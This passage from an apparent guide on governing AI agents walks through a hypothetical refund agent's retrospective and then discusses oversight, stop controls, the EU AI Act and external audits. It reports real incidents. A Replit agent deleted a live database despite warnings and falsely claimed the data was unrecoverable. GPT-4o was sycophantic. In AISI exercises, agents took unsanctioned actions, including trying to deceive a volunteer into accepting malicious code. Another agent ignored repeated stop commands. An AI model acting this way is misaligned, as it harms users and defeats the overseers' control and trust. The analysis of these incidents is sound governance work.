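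The governance retrospective starts with the permission. The refunds manager approved the £200 limit on evidence about the old model, and the brief stated that the approval would lapse at once if anyone changed the model. The engineers treated the new version as a medium-risk change because the supplier had called it minor, so nobody asked the manager to approve it. For three weeks, the agent worked under an expired approval, and the payment system could not detect that it had expired.

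The release tests could not have revealed the fault. The testers used 300 past requests that the agent had completed alone under the old limit, so none involved a refund above £50. A random sample of 300 from all requests would still have had a 22% chance of missing the fault, since it affects 50 requests in 10,000 (0.995^300 ≈ 0.22).

Another check had lapsed. The manager had approved the higher limit on condition that staff audit 200 of the newly unreviewed refunds each week. The reviewers did this for a month but stopped when a colleague left, because the condition did not name anyone to do it. One week's audit would have contained six or seven of the wrongful refunds, all of the same kind. The audit costs about £240 a week in staff time, and finding the fault after one week would have saved £9,000.

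The group also learns that the confirmation gate the retailer gave up would probably have exposed the fault in the first week. Under the £50 limit, all these refunds would have gone to reviewers, who would have stopped about 30 a week at their estimated catch rate of 61%. That would have raised weekly overrides from 60 to about 90 and probably pushed the override rate past its control limit. With the limit at £200, the override rate stayed at 3% throughout.

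If the retailer finds the fault on 2 March, the retrospective might produce these changes:

| What changes | The change | Owner | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | The payment system restores the £50 limit whenever the model version changes, until the refunds manager approves the new version | Payments engineer | 13 March |
| Release gate | Tests include at least 100 cases from every range of values that the agent can pay alone | Head of testing | 20 March |
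| Threshold | Three wrongful refunds of the same kind in one weekly audit restore the £50 limit | Fraud analyst | 6 March |
| Brief | The brief names the auditor and a deputy, and the £200 limit lapses after any week without an audit | Refunds manager | 6 March |

The group shouldn't assume that the higher limit was a mistake. By the retailer's earlier estimates, the limit and the automated check together save £1,757 a week in reviewers' time and £1,080 in wrongful refunds. After £240 for the audit, that leaves about £2,600 a week, so the incident used up roughly five weeks of savings. The retailer could tolerate one such incident a year, but not one a month.

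### Incidents with public accounts

Organisations seldom publish retrospectives in this form, but several have published enough about a failure for readers to distinguish their repairs from their changes to decision-making and oversight.

In July 2025, an agent on Replit, a platform that builds apps from plain-language requests, deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin was building for SaaStr, his community for software businesses. SaaStr reports that the database held 1,206 records of executives and about as many company profiles, and that the agent had ignored eleven warnings in capital letters not to change anything. The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, Lemkin later said that the data was real but the app was a demo, and that the main loss was about 100 hours of work.

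SaaStr describes the agent as having "panicked" and "lied". Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible", as Fortune (2025) reported. Masad's description is more useful because it leads to the question of what the agent was permitted to do. Replit used a single database for preview, testing and live data, so any agent that could experiment could also delete live data. Lemkin's warnings, however emphatic, were instructions to a model, and SaaStr says it was impossible to enforce a real code freeze on the platform.

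Replit now says in its documentation that the agent cannot modify the live database. The agent can still delete a table from the development copy, and that deletion reaches the live database when the user publishes the app. Before that happens, Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval, so the last protection depends on the user reading the warning.

Two months after the deletion, Replit (2025) also began letting users choose among four levels of autonomy, the highest of which it describes as completely autonomous planning. Users now make this decision, but they may not know what the agent can access. Lemkin, for example, had never imagined that his preview and live databases were the same.

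In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged their anger. This was a model release, not an agent acting on live systems, but OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is unusually open about who knew what before the launch. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. Its other tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good, but some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the good results and chose to launch.

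OpenAI calls this "the wrong call". It completed the rollout on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began a full rollback on Monday. Its early technical explanation is that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI also changed its governance, committing to block launches over bad behaviour on qualitative evidence, even when user trials look good. But it doesn't say how serious a tester's doubt must be to block a launch or who judges it, so a team in a hurry could make the same choice under the new rule.

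In December 2025, an outage affected Amazon Web Services (AWS) Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes and that it chose to delete and recreate part of the system. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the outage lasted 13 hours and the tools had an operator's permissions with no mandatory peer review. Amazon blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool. It also called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage entirely false.

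The two accounts differ on whether Kiro or the engineer made the mistake, but in both, someone had access that was too broad, and Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access only afterwards. In either case, a retrospective would examine who set up the role with that access and why one person could use it unchecked.

A second dispute followed in March 2026, when Amazon's retail site had four serious incidents in a week, including one that kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites Financial Times reporting that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but that someone deleted the reference before the meeting about them. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that one, an engineer followed bad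 advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the error spread further than it should have.

Outsiders can't tell whether the deletion corrected a mistake or removed an awkward finding. An organisation can avoid that doubt by keeping both drafts and recording why the text changed.

Accounts of Amazon's response differ too. Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge, told staff that temporary practices would add "controlled friction" to changes in about 335 critical systems, according to NDTV, which cites Business Insider. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* puts the duration at 90 days. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. Both accounts could be true if the extra checks apply to every change, whether a person or an AI tool wrote it. Because the measures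 are temporary, someone should be responsible from the start for deciding what happens when they expire.

On 28 July 2026, security staff at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI models for the government, noticed unusual traffic leaving a research system. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in a cybersecurity exercise had taken 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive a volunteer into accepting malicious code, and the volunteer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier.

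Although 17 of the 19 actions came from one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, AISI also examined its own decisions. It had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters to measure the most the models could do. It had judged the risk of open access acceptable for earlier models but "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". This finding directly answers the fourth question on the list. AISI's failure was the same as the retailer's, since both relied on evidence about an older model.

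AISI is less certain about the technical cause. In some runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no legitimate solution, but agents also misbehaved when they had the instructions they needed. AISI cannot yet say how far the agents believed they were in a fictional test. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' models. AISI plans an independent review by METR, which might answer some of these questions.

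| Incident | Technical repair | Change in decisions or oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Replit, 2025 | Better tools for restoring data; agent can consult Replit's own documentation | Agent loses write access to live data; new planning-only mode in which it changes nothing |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Return to the earlier model | Behaviour problems can block a launch; tests for sycophancy before release; optional early trial for volunteers |
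| Amazon, December 2025 | Not described in detail | Mandatory peer review for production access |
| Amazon, March 2026 | Updated internal guidance | Reported extra checks on changes to critical systems |
| AISI, 2026 | Finer network controls; checks that each task is solvable as intended | Staff must justify internet access for each evaluation; live monitoring that can block actions |

In these statements, no organisation names a person responsible for each change or gives a deadline for it, though they may well have both internally. Replit's main change is the easiest for an outsider to confirm, because any customer can test it by asking the agent to edit live data.

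### Sorting incidents by layer

Most of these failures had causes at several levels, from a model's behaviour to a manager's decision. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) proposes sorting such causes into four layers, each with its own body of theory.

| Layer | Theory it draws on | Typical failure | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | Control theory | The agent drifts from its task, or nobody can observe its state | The new model misreads the policy on late orders |
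| Groups of agents | Complex adaptive systems | One agent's error spreads through others | None, because the agent works alone |
| People and agents together | Cybernetics, the study of regulation and feedback | People have more to oversee than they can absorb, so oversight becomes ceremonial | Staff stop the weekly audit |
| The whole fleet in operation | Site reliability engineering | Quality falls without anyone noticing, or no rollback exists | The release tests contain no refunds above £50 |

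Telukunta and colleagues report that 82% of documented failures of agents in production involved more than one layer. If so, a post-mortem that looks only at the agent will usually miss something. The table might also help a group notice a level it has not discussed.

The 82% figure is weak evidence, however. Almost any incident will involve several layers if investigators look hard enough, so the figure depends on how thoroughly they coded each case and how much the public record contained. Organisations also tend to publish their more complicated failures. The framework's three supporting studies classify past failures, existing tools and public deployments, but none compares organisations that use CASE with ones that don't. For now the framework is an untested proposal, and a retrospective doesn't need it.

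One of its ideas would suit the retailer anyway. Telukunta and colleagues extend the error budget from a service's availability to the quality of an agent's decisions, and reduce the agent's autonomy as it uses up the budget. The retailer's rule of restoring the £50 limit after a bad audit is a simple version of this.

### Why findings are filed and forgotten

AWS's *Operational recovery and consumption monitoring* describes five levels of maturity in how organisations recover from agents' failures. The levels differ partly in what organisations do with the lessons from an incident.

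| Level | What happens to the lessons |
|---|---|
| 1. Initial | They stay in the heads of whoever dealt with the failure |
| 2. Emerging | Teams review significant incidents and file the findings, but don't systematically update their instructions for staff |
| 3. Defined | Reviews feed a central, searchable store of knowledge, and staff talk through emergency procedures in exercises |
| 4. Proactive | Named owners keep the entries current, and staff update procedures after full practice drills |
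| 5. Optimized | Lessons change both the automatic recovery and the manual procedures in the next version |

AWS warns that an organisation at the second level learns lessons from incidents but doesn't build on them. It gives no figures on how many organisations are at each level, or on whether those at higher levels have fewer incidents. The third level is also not enough for a governance retrospective, because the retailer could enter the late-order fault in a searchable database, tag it carefully, and still leave the agent's permissions unchanged.

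Lunney and colleagues drew on thousands of post-mortems at Google and found that the most common shortcoming was a lack of follow-up. On average, teams completed high-priority follow-up actions sooner than low-priority ones. But among the actions still open, those with the second-highest priority had been waiting almost as long as those with the lowest. Priority labels seem to help for the first few weeks but very little after that.

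Lunney and colleagues say the surest way to leave an action unfinished is to give it no owner, and the retailer's abandoned audit fits this pattern. Actions also often go unfinished when one team assigns them to another without asking. The retailer's retrospective assigns its most important change to a payments engineer, who should attend to say whether 13 March is realistic. Lunney and colleagues also advise closing actions that nobody will ever have time for, because a long list of them hides those that still matter. Closing an action from a governance finding should require a named person to accept the risk.

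Everyone wants the agent to work again after a fault, but the people who must make a governance change are often the ones it will inconvenience. For example, tying the £200 limit to the model version will send up to 1,600 more refunds a week to reviewers after every update, until the manager approves the new version. One remedy is to block any increase in the agent's autonomy at the release gate while an action from a retrospective is overdue. Teams that want a higher limit would then have a reason to finish those actions.

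As with the pre-deployment checklist, a completed form proves little, so the owner should supply evidence, such as a test showing that a new model version brings back the £50 limit.

A few months without a serious incident are also weak evidence that the retrospective worked. If serious incidents happened independently and averaged two a year, the chance of seeing none in the next three months would be e^(−0.5), or about 61%, even if the retrospective had changed nothing. The retailer will learn more by testing each change than by waiting for the next incident.

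### Blame and accountability

The blameless tradition holds that searching for someone to punish would ruin a retrospective, and asking who granted a permission may sound like such a search. In 2013 the engineer John Allspaw described on his blog, Kitchen Soap, how the online marketplace Etsy rejected what the safety researcher Sidney Dekker calls the "Bad Apple Theory", the belief that an organisation can remove human error by removing the people who err. Lunney and colleagues suggest asking whether a new employee, or a sleepy engineer at four in the morning, could have made the same mistake, and why the system allowed it.

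When an incident involves an agent, reviewers can blame the model as well as a person. If they stop at "the AI panicked" or "user error", they don't learn why one mistake by a model or a person was enough to cause the damage. If AISI had attributed its incident to one model's misconduct, it might have kept open internet access as its default.

An agent's logs are usually much better than the records of human decisions. They can show which tool the agent called and when, but not why the refunds manager believed the model update was minor, or whether an engineer had doubts and kept quiet. Only those people can explain this, and they are less likely to do so if their jobs depend on the answer. A blameless approach is therefore more valuable for the governance questions than for the technical ones.

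The objection to blamelessness is that it lets decision-makers escape responsibility. Allspaw asked whether it lets everyone off the hook and answered "No. Well, maybe", depending on what "off the hook" means. He wanted a "just culture" that balances safety with accountability. Code for America's *From Accident to Investment* describes the aim as "forward-looking accountability". Practitioners still find the balance hard. One session description from the software conference QCon SF acknowledges that openness about error can seem to conflict with an organisation's wish for accountability, and another argues that blameless post-mortems are not enough.

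The objection is strongest when it concerns people with power. It is fair to assume that an engineer who mistypes a command at night did their best with what they knew, but an executive who raises a limit for the third time, after two audits advised against it, had better information and ignored it. If a review attributes that decision to "the process", staff will notice that it protects the person most able to change the process.

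An organisation can resolve much of the conflict by separating answering for a decision from being punished for it. The agent owner should explain what they approved, what evidence they had and what they will change, and the record should identify them by role. OpenAI came close to this when it said its launch decision was wrong, described the evidence available at the time and changed its rule, without publicly naming or disciplining anyone. If OpenAI had also identified the decision-maker's role, it would have been clearer who has to apply the new rule.

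Some conduct, such as deleting logs or knowingly bypassing a release gate, falls outside the assumption of good faith. It should go to a separate disciplinary process run by different people, so that witnesses in the retrospective don't feel they are helping to build a case against someone. The organisation should publish the rules on which conduct is disciplinary before any incident, because staff won't trust rules that managers write afterwards.

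An organisation can also respond to repeated poor decisions without punishing anyone. If the refunds manager has twice let an approval lapse unnoticed, the retailer can require a second signature for any limit above £50, much as it would restrict an agent that kept making the same mistake.

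## Who may approve, who may stop the agent and who checks from outside

The refunds manager both proposed and approved the £200 limit. The retailer's rules allowed this, although the manager's department had the most to gain. Suppose that department pays for reviewers' time and the finance department pays for wrongful refunds. Without the automated check, the higher limit would have cost the retailer £2,400 a week overall, but the manager's accounts would have shown a saving of £1,920.

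An honest manager could easily misjudge whether to give an agent more autonomy, because the savings appear in a report the manager sees every week and the losses appear in someone else's report. A team that gains from an agent's added autonomy should help decide on it, since the team knows the work, but it shouldn't decide alone.

### Separating the powers

The retailer has four powers to allocate: proposing a change, approving it, stopping the agent, and reviewing how people made those decisions.

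| Power | Who might hold it | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Propose a change | Anyone who works with the agent | The agent owner must update the risk brief first |
| Approve it | The refunds manager and the head of finance | Both must agree before the agent gets more autonomy |
| Stop the agent | Any reviewer, engineer, fraud analyst or duty manager | Whoever stops it cannot restart it alone |
| Review the decisions | An internal auditor who reports to the board | The auditor takes no part in proposing or approving changes |

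AWS's top tier of changes needs approval from the technical lead and the business owner, who may both want the change. Finance bears the losses and gains nothing from faster refunds, so the head of finance has the opposite bias and might refuse every proposal if deciding alone. If the two approvers can't agree, the limit should stay where it is until the managing director decides.

Adding a second approver can weaken a review if each approver assumes that the other has read the brief. IMDA warns that accountability becomes diffuse when many people are involved in an agent's lifecycle. The retailer could make the refunds manager answer for how the agent treats customers, and the head of finance for whether the retailer can afford the worst outcome. The refunds manager would still be the agent owner.

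In IMDA's example of how to divide responsibilities, senior leaders define the permitted uses and the limits on data access, product teams build, test and monitor the agent, and security teams set baseline protections and look for weaknesses. The example gives no team explicit power to halt the agent, and product teams monitor their own work. PwC Singapore has a separate risk team that assesses each use and advises on controls, though IMDA doesn't say the team can refuse one. Neither arrangement comes with evidence that it reduces failures.

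A shop with three employees can't divide the work this way. Its co-owner or outside accountant could approve increases in autonomy, and its payment provider could enforce a daily cap that one person can't raise alone. A friend in a similar business could read 50 random refunds every quarter, which takes a little over three hours at four minutes each. If 5% of refunds were wrongful, the friend would have a 92% chance of seeing at least one. An owner who works entirely alone can at least write down the reasons for a change and wait three days before making it. Waiting helps prevent hasty changes but does little about self-interest, so the owner should probably keep the confirmation gate.

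### Stopping and restarting

The retailer's first risk brief let only the owner or the duty manager stop the agent. That rule was too narrow, because a reviewer might notice a problem first and the duty manager might be at lunch.

Some arithmetic shows how readily staff should use the power. Under the £50 limit, the agent could pay at most £400,000 a week without review, or about £2,400 an hour if requests arrive around the clock. Suppose a two-hour stop costs £100 in staff time and complaints. A fault that made the agent pay every claim would cost up to £4,800 in those two hours, so stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of such a fault is above

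£100 ÷ £4,800 ≈ 2%.

A reviewer who is 95% sure that nothing is wrong should therefore still stop the agent. But a slow fault, such as one that causes 50 wrong £50 refunds a week, costs about £30 in two hours, so the reviewer can report it to the owner and let the agent run in the meantime.

Staff won't stop the agent if they are reprimanded for false alarms. The retailer should thank people for reasonable stops and, if one person stops the agent every day, find out what that person is seeing. Telukunta and colleagues draw on the cyberneticist Stafford Beer's idea of an "algedonic" channel, through which a severe alarm bypasses the management hierarchy and goes straight to the accountable person. At the retailer, pressing stop could notify the refunds manager and the head of finance at once, without going through a team leader who is worried about the queue.

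The stop control has to work even if the agent ignores instructions. Summer Yue told her agent three times to stop deleting emails, and it carried on. The retailer should therefore revoke its agent's access to the payment system, cancel pending payments and keep the logs. Stopping some agents abruptly is dangerous. An agent moving records between two databases could leave both incomplete, so its designers need to define a safe stopping point.

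Restarting an agent restores its permissions, so it should be done with more care than stopping it. After a clear false alarm, the owner and the person who stopped the agent can agree to restart it within minutes. After a real fault, the people who approve increases in autonomy should first see either a test showing that the repair works or a temporary limit that contains the fault.

They will be under pressure, because about 1,150 requests build up each day the agent is off. The retailer should decide in advance how long customers can wait and when staff will take over the most urgent claims. It should also release the backlog gradually, because an agent that clears a day's requests in ten minutes could do a day's damage in that time if the repair has failed.

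### Rehearsing the stop

A stop procedure can fail after a routine change, such as when someone changes a password, moves the instructions to another site or adds a second payment route that the stop switch doesn't cover. These changes don't affect the agent's daily work, so nobody notices the problem until an emergency.

Telukunta and colleagues recommend borrowing from chaos engineering, in which engineers deliberately cause faults to check that safeguards work in practice. In a drill, the retailer could send the agent fake claims from test accounts, tell the duty manager that payments look wrong, and then time how long test payments continue to go out.

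Suppose the first drill takes 22 minutes. The duty manager spends eight minutes finding the instructions and ten finding a colleague with the right access, and queued payments keep going out for another four. At the maximum rate, the delay would have cost nearly £900. The retailer could give every duty manager access, put the instructions beside the switch and make the switch cancel queued payments. If the next drill takes three minutes, the possible loss falls to about £120.

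Some drills should run at night or while the owner is on holiday, because otherwise the usual expert will step in and hide the weakness. Staff should also practise the restart, and repeat the drill whenever someone changes the payment system. A quarterly drill would match AWS's advice to test rollback every quarter.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

So far the retailer has chosen these arrangements for itself. The EU AI Act makes some of them compulsory, mainly for "high-risk" systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the high-risk uses. The Act distinguishes providers, who develop a system, from deployers, who use it.

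For example, IMDA describes X0PA, a software company that sells recruitment agents. The agents score and rank job applicants, but human recruiters decide whom to shortlist and make the final selection. Under the Act, X0PA would be the provider, and an employer in the EU that used its agents would be a deployer.

| Duty | Who has it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, reject or reverse its output, and bring it to a safe halt |
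| Use and monitoring (Article 26) | Deployer | Assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend use if it may pose a serious risk |
| Post-market monitoring (Article 72) | Provider | Follow a plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its life |
| Serious-incident reports (Article 73) | Provider | Report to the authorities within 15 days of learning of an incident, 10 days if someone has died, or 2 days if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure |

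A deployer that discovers a serious incident must tell the provider immediately, and then the authorities. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The retailer's 150 wrongful refunds would not qualify, but a recruitment agent's illegal rejection of older applicants might.

A "substantial modification" is a change made after release that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. It generally requires a new assessment, and a deployer who makes one takes on the provider's duties. An employer that rewrote X0PA's ranking criteria could therefore take on those duties without expecting to. The definition gives providers a good reason to describe likely changes in advance,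 which also helps them prepare for a release gate.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them six days before that date, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as machinery. The change is easy to miss, and a paper by Telukunta and colleagues dated 12 August still gave August 2026 as the date for human oversight.

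The articles on post-market monitoring and incident reports are in a different chapter from the postponed duties. But they concern high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are also postponed, so these articles probably have little practical effect on such systems until the later dates.

Other parts of the Act already apply. AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, confirms that new bans on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material took effect on 2 December 2026. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents since August 2025. Since August 2026, people dealing directly with an AI system must be told that it is AI unless this is obvious, which would matter to the retailer if it served customers in the EU.

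The amendment gives companies extra time, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that it gives the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement.

The refund agent is probably not high-risk, because the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include paying refunds. That could change if the retailer let the agent decide which customers may pay in instalments, because the list includes assessing people's creditworthiness. Consumer law applies either way, so a customer who is legally entitled to a refund is still entitled to it if the agent refuses.

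The law also leaves much to the contract between the retailer and its model supplier. IMDA recommends using that contract to settle who is responsible for security, performance and data protection, and asking for records of tool calls. If the supplier refuses, IMDA advises reconsidering whether the deployment is within the organisation's risk tolerance. The retailer should also ask for notice before the supplier replaces a model.

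### US bank guidance

American banks have no equivalent list of duties for agents, and the April 2026 guidance on model risk does not cover them.

A bank that ran the refund agent could still use the guidance's idea of "effective challenge". An internal auditor who could only send recommendations to the refunds manager would not meet that standard, because the auditor could not force a change.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

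AI laboratories have started to let outsiders examine their risk judgements. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out eight claims about misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that conflicts with what people intend. Anthropic argues, among other things, that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that it is very unlikely to have missed severe and pervasive misalignment, and that its safeguards would probably prevent several other kinds of misalignment from causing a catastrophe. A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

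Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), checked this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

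The reason for METR's agreement matters because capabilities are the part of the argument most likely to change. If a retailer's auditor concluded that an agent was safe only because it could not yet make payments, the retailer should not rely on that conclusion after connecting a payment tool. METR's agreement likewise gives little reassurance about a more capable model.

The review also shows the value of letting outside reviewers see private evidence. Examples that the company had left out of the public version led Jurkovic and colleagues to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

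The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could question its reasoning but not search the underlying records. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication but did neither, and the reviewers changed no conclusions in response to its feedback.

METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic both sets such thresholds and decides whether its models have crossed them, much as the refunds manager both proposed and approved the £200 limit.

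Evaluators with more access may still be unable to publish what they see. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw extensive private data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers can't judge the redacted evidence for themselves.

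### How independent the evaluators are

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was getting employee-like access. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared the arrangement to bank supervisors working inside the banks they oversee.

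Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that the company cannot revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

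METR's published criticism is some evidence that these ties have not silenced it, although outsiders can't tell whether its reviews would have been harsher without them. The objection about authority is harder to answer. A bank supervisor has legal powers, and the bank can't dismiss it. METR can embarrass Anthropic but can't make it delay a model, and Anthropic can end METR's access.

Even perfectly independent auditors would face a further difficulty. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that discussion of auditing is ahead of the science. Financial auditors check standard claims against accepted rules, but AI companies do not make standard claims about safety, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Until they do, an auditor's opinion rests partly on judgement, which others can examine only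 if they can see the evidence. Cotra's argument implies that Anthropic's redactions are a more serious problem than they first appear, even if each was reasonable.

### The six companies' deadlines

On 3 December 2026 the White House announced deadlines for commitments by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which had signed its AI accord in September. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, each company promised to set up its own safety-monitoring team and engage an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. They are also to announce by then how they will introduce controls that, among other things, keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company "will aim" to have an independent board committee review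 its compliance by then.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for auditors to finish their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The published terms also don't specify what an auditor may see, what it must publish or what happens if it finds a serious problem. The order of the deadlines is also odd, since companies must hire auditors a month before they need any standards to audit.

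The commitments bind developers of models and chips. A retailer that uses a model has no new duties under them, but it might benefit indirectly if customers learn more from audits about how a model behaves.

### Paperwork and commercial pressure

Critics say outside duties mostly produce documents. Ontario's hospitals reported at least 98% compliance with a surgical checklist without a clear fall in deaths, and a company can likewise prepare the paperwork for an AI audit without making its agents safer. Telukunta and colleagues cite work arguing that a one-time audit can't oversee agents that keep choosing new paths. An auditor who visited the retailer in March would have missed a habit that customers developed in April. Outside rules are also general, and legislators would not have anticipated something as specific as claims for £49.

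A more serious worry is that paperwork creates false confidence. Managers may treat a signed audit as permission to stop checking the agent, and customers may think somebody with real power has approved it.

Critics argue that a company's own reviews eventually give way to commercial pressure. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. One is that a revision of Anthropic's safety policy dropped unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company could not give enough assurance about risk. Calvin also objects to a second, weaker framework that has no binding rules on the use of models inside the company.

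Amodei replied that Anthropic needed the flexibility and listed decisions that had been commercially costly, such as strong safeguards against biological misuse and support for a California safety law. He also agreed that some of Calvin's examples were mistakes.

Calvin's list shows that a company can weaken promises that only it enforces, but doesn't prove that commercial pressure was the reason. Anthropic raised its risk rating in August, which is some evidence against that explanation because a company that always yielded to pressure would probably not have done so. Still, Anthropic decided when to hold firm and when to be flexible, and outsiders had no say.

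Past checks suggest that outside review helps, provided that the reviewers get evidence. Anthropic found the fourth case of its models reaching real systems only because staff were preparing transcripts for METR, so the review helped before METR had read anything. METR then found weaknesses in Anthropic's argument that the public version did not reveal. Both examples come from one unusually open company, and neither shows that outside review prevented harm.

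An outside check is most likely to become mere paperwork when the checker accepts documents as proof and has no effect on what happens next. If the retailer hires an auditor, it should let the auditor choose the sample of refunds, read the original customer messages, and attempt a £51 refund without approval. The auditor's report should go to the board before the refunds manager can edit it. The retailer should also agree beforehand that a serious finding freezes the agent's limits until the board has replied in writing, so that ignoring the auditor has consequences for the department.
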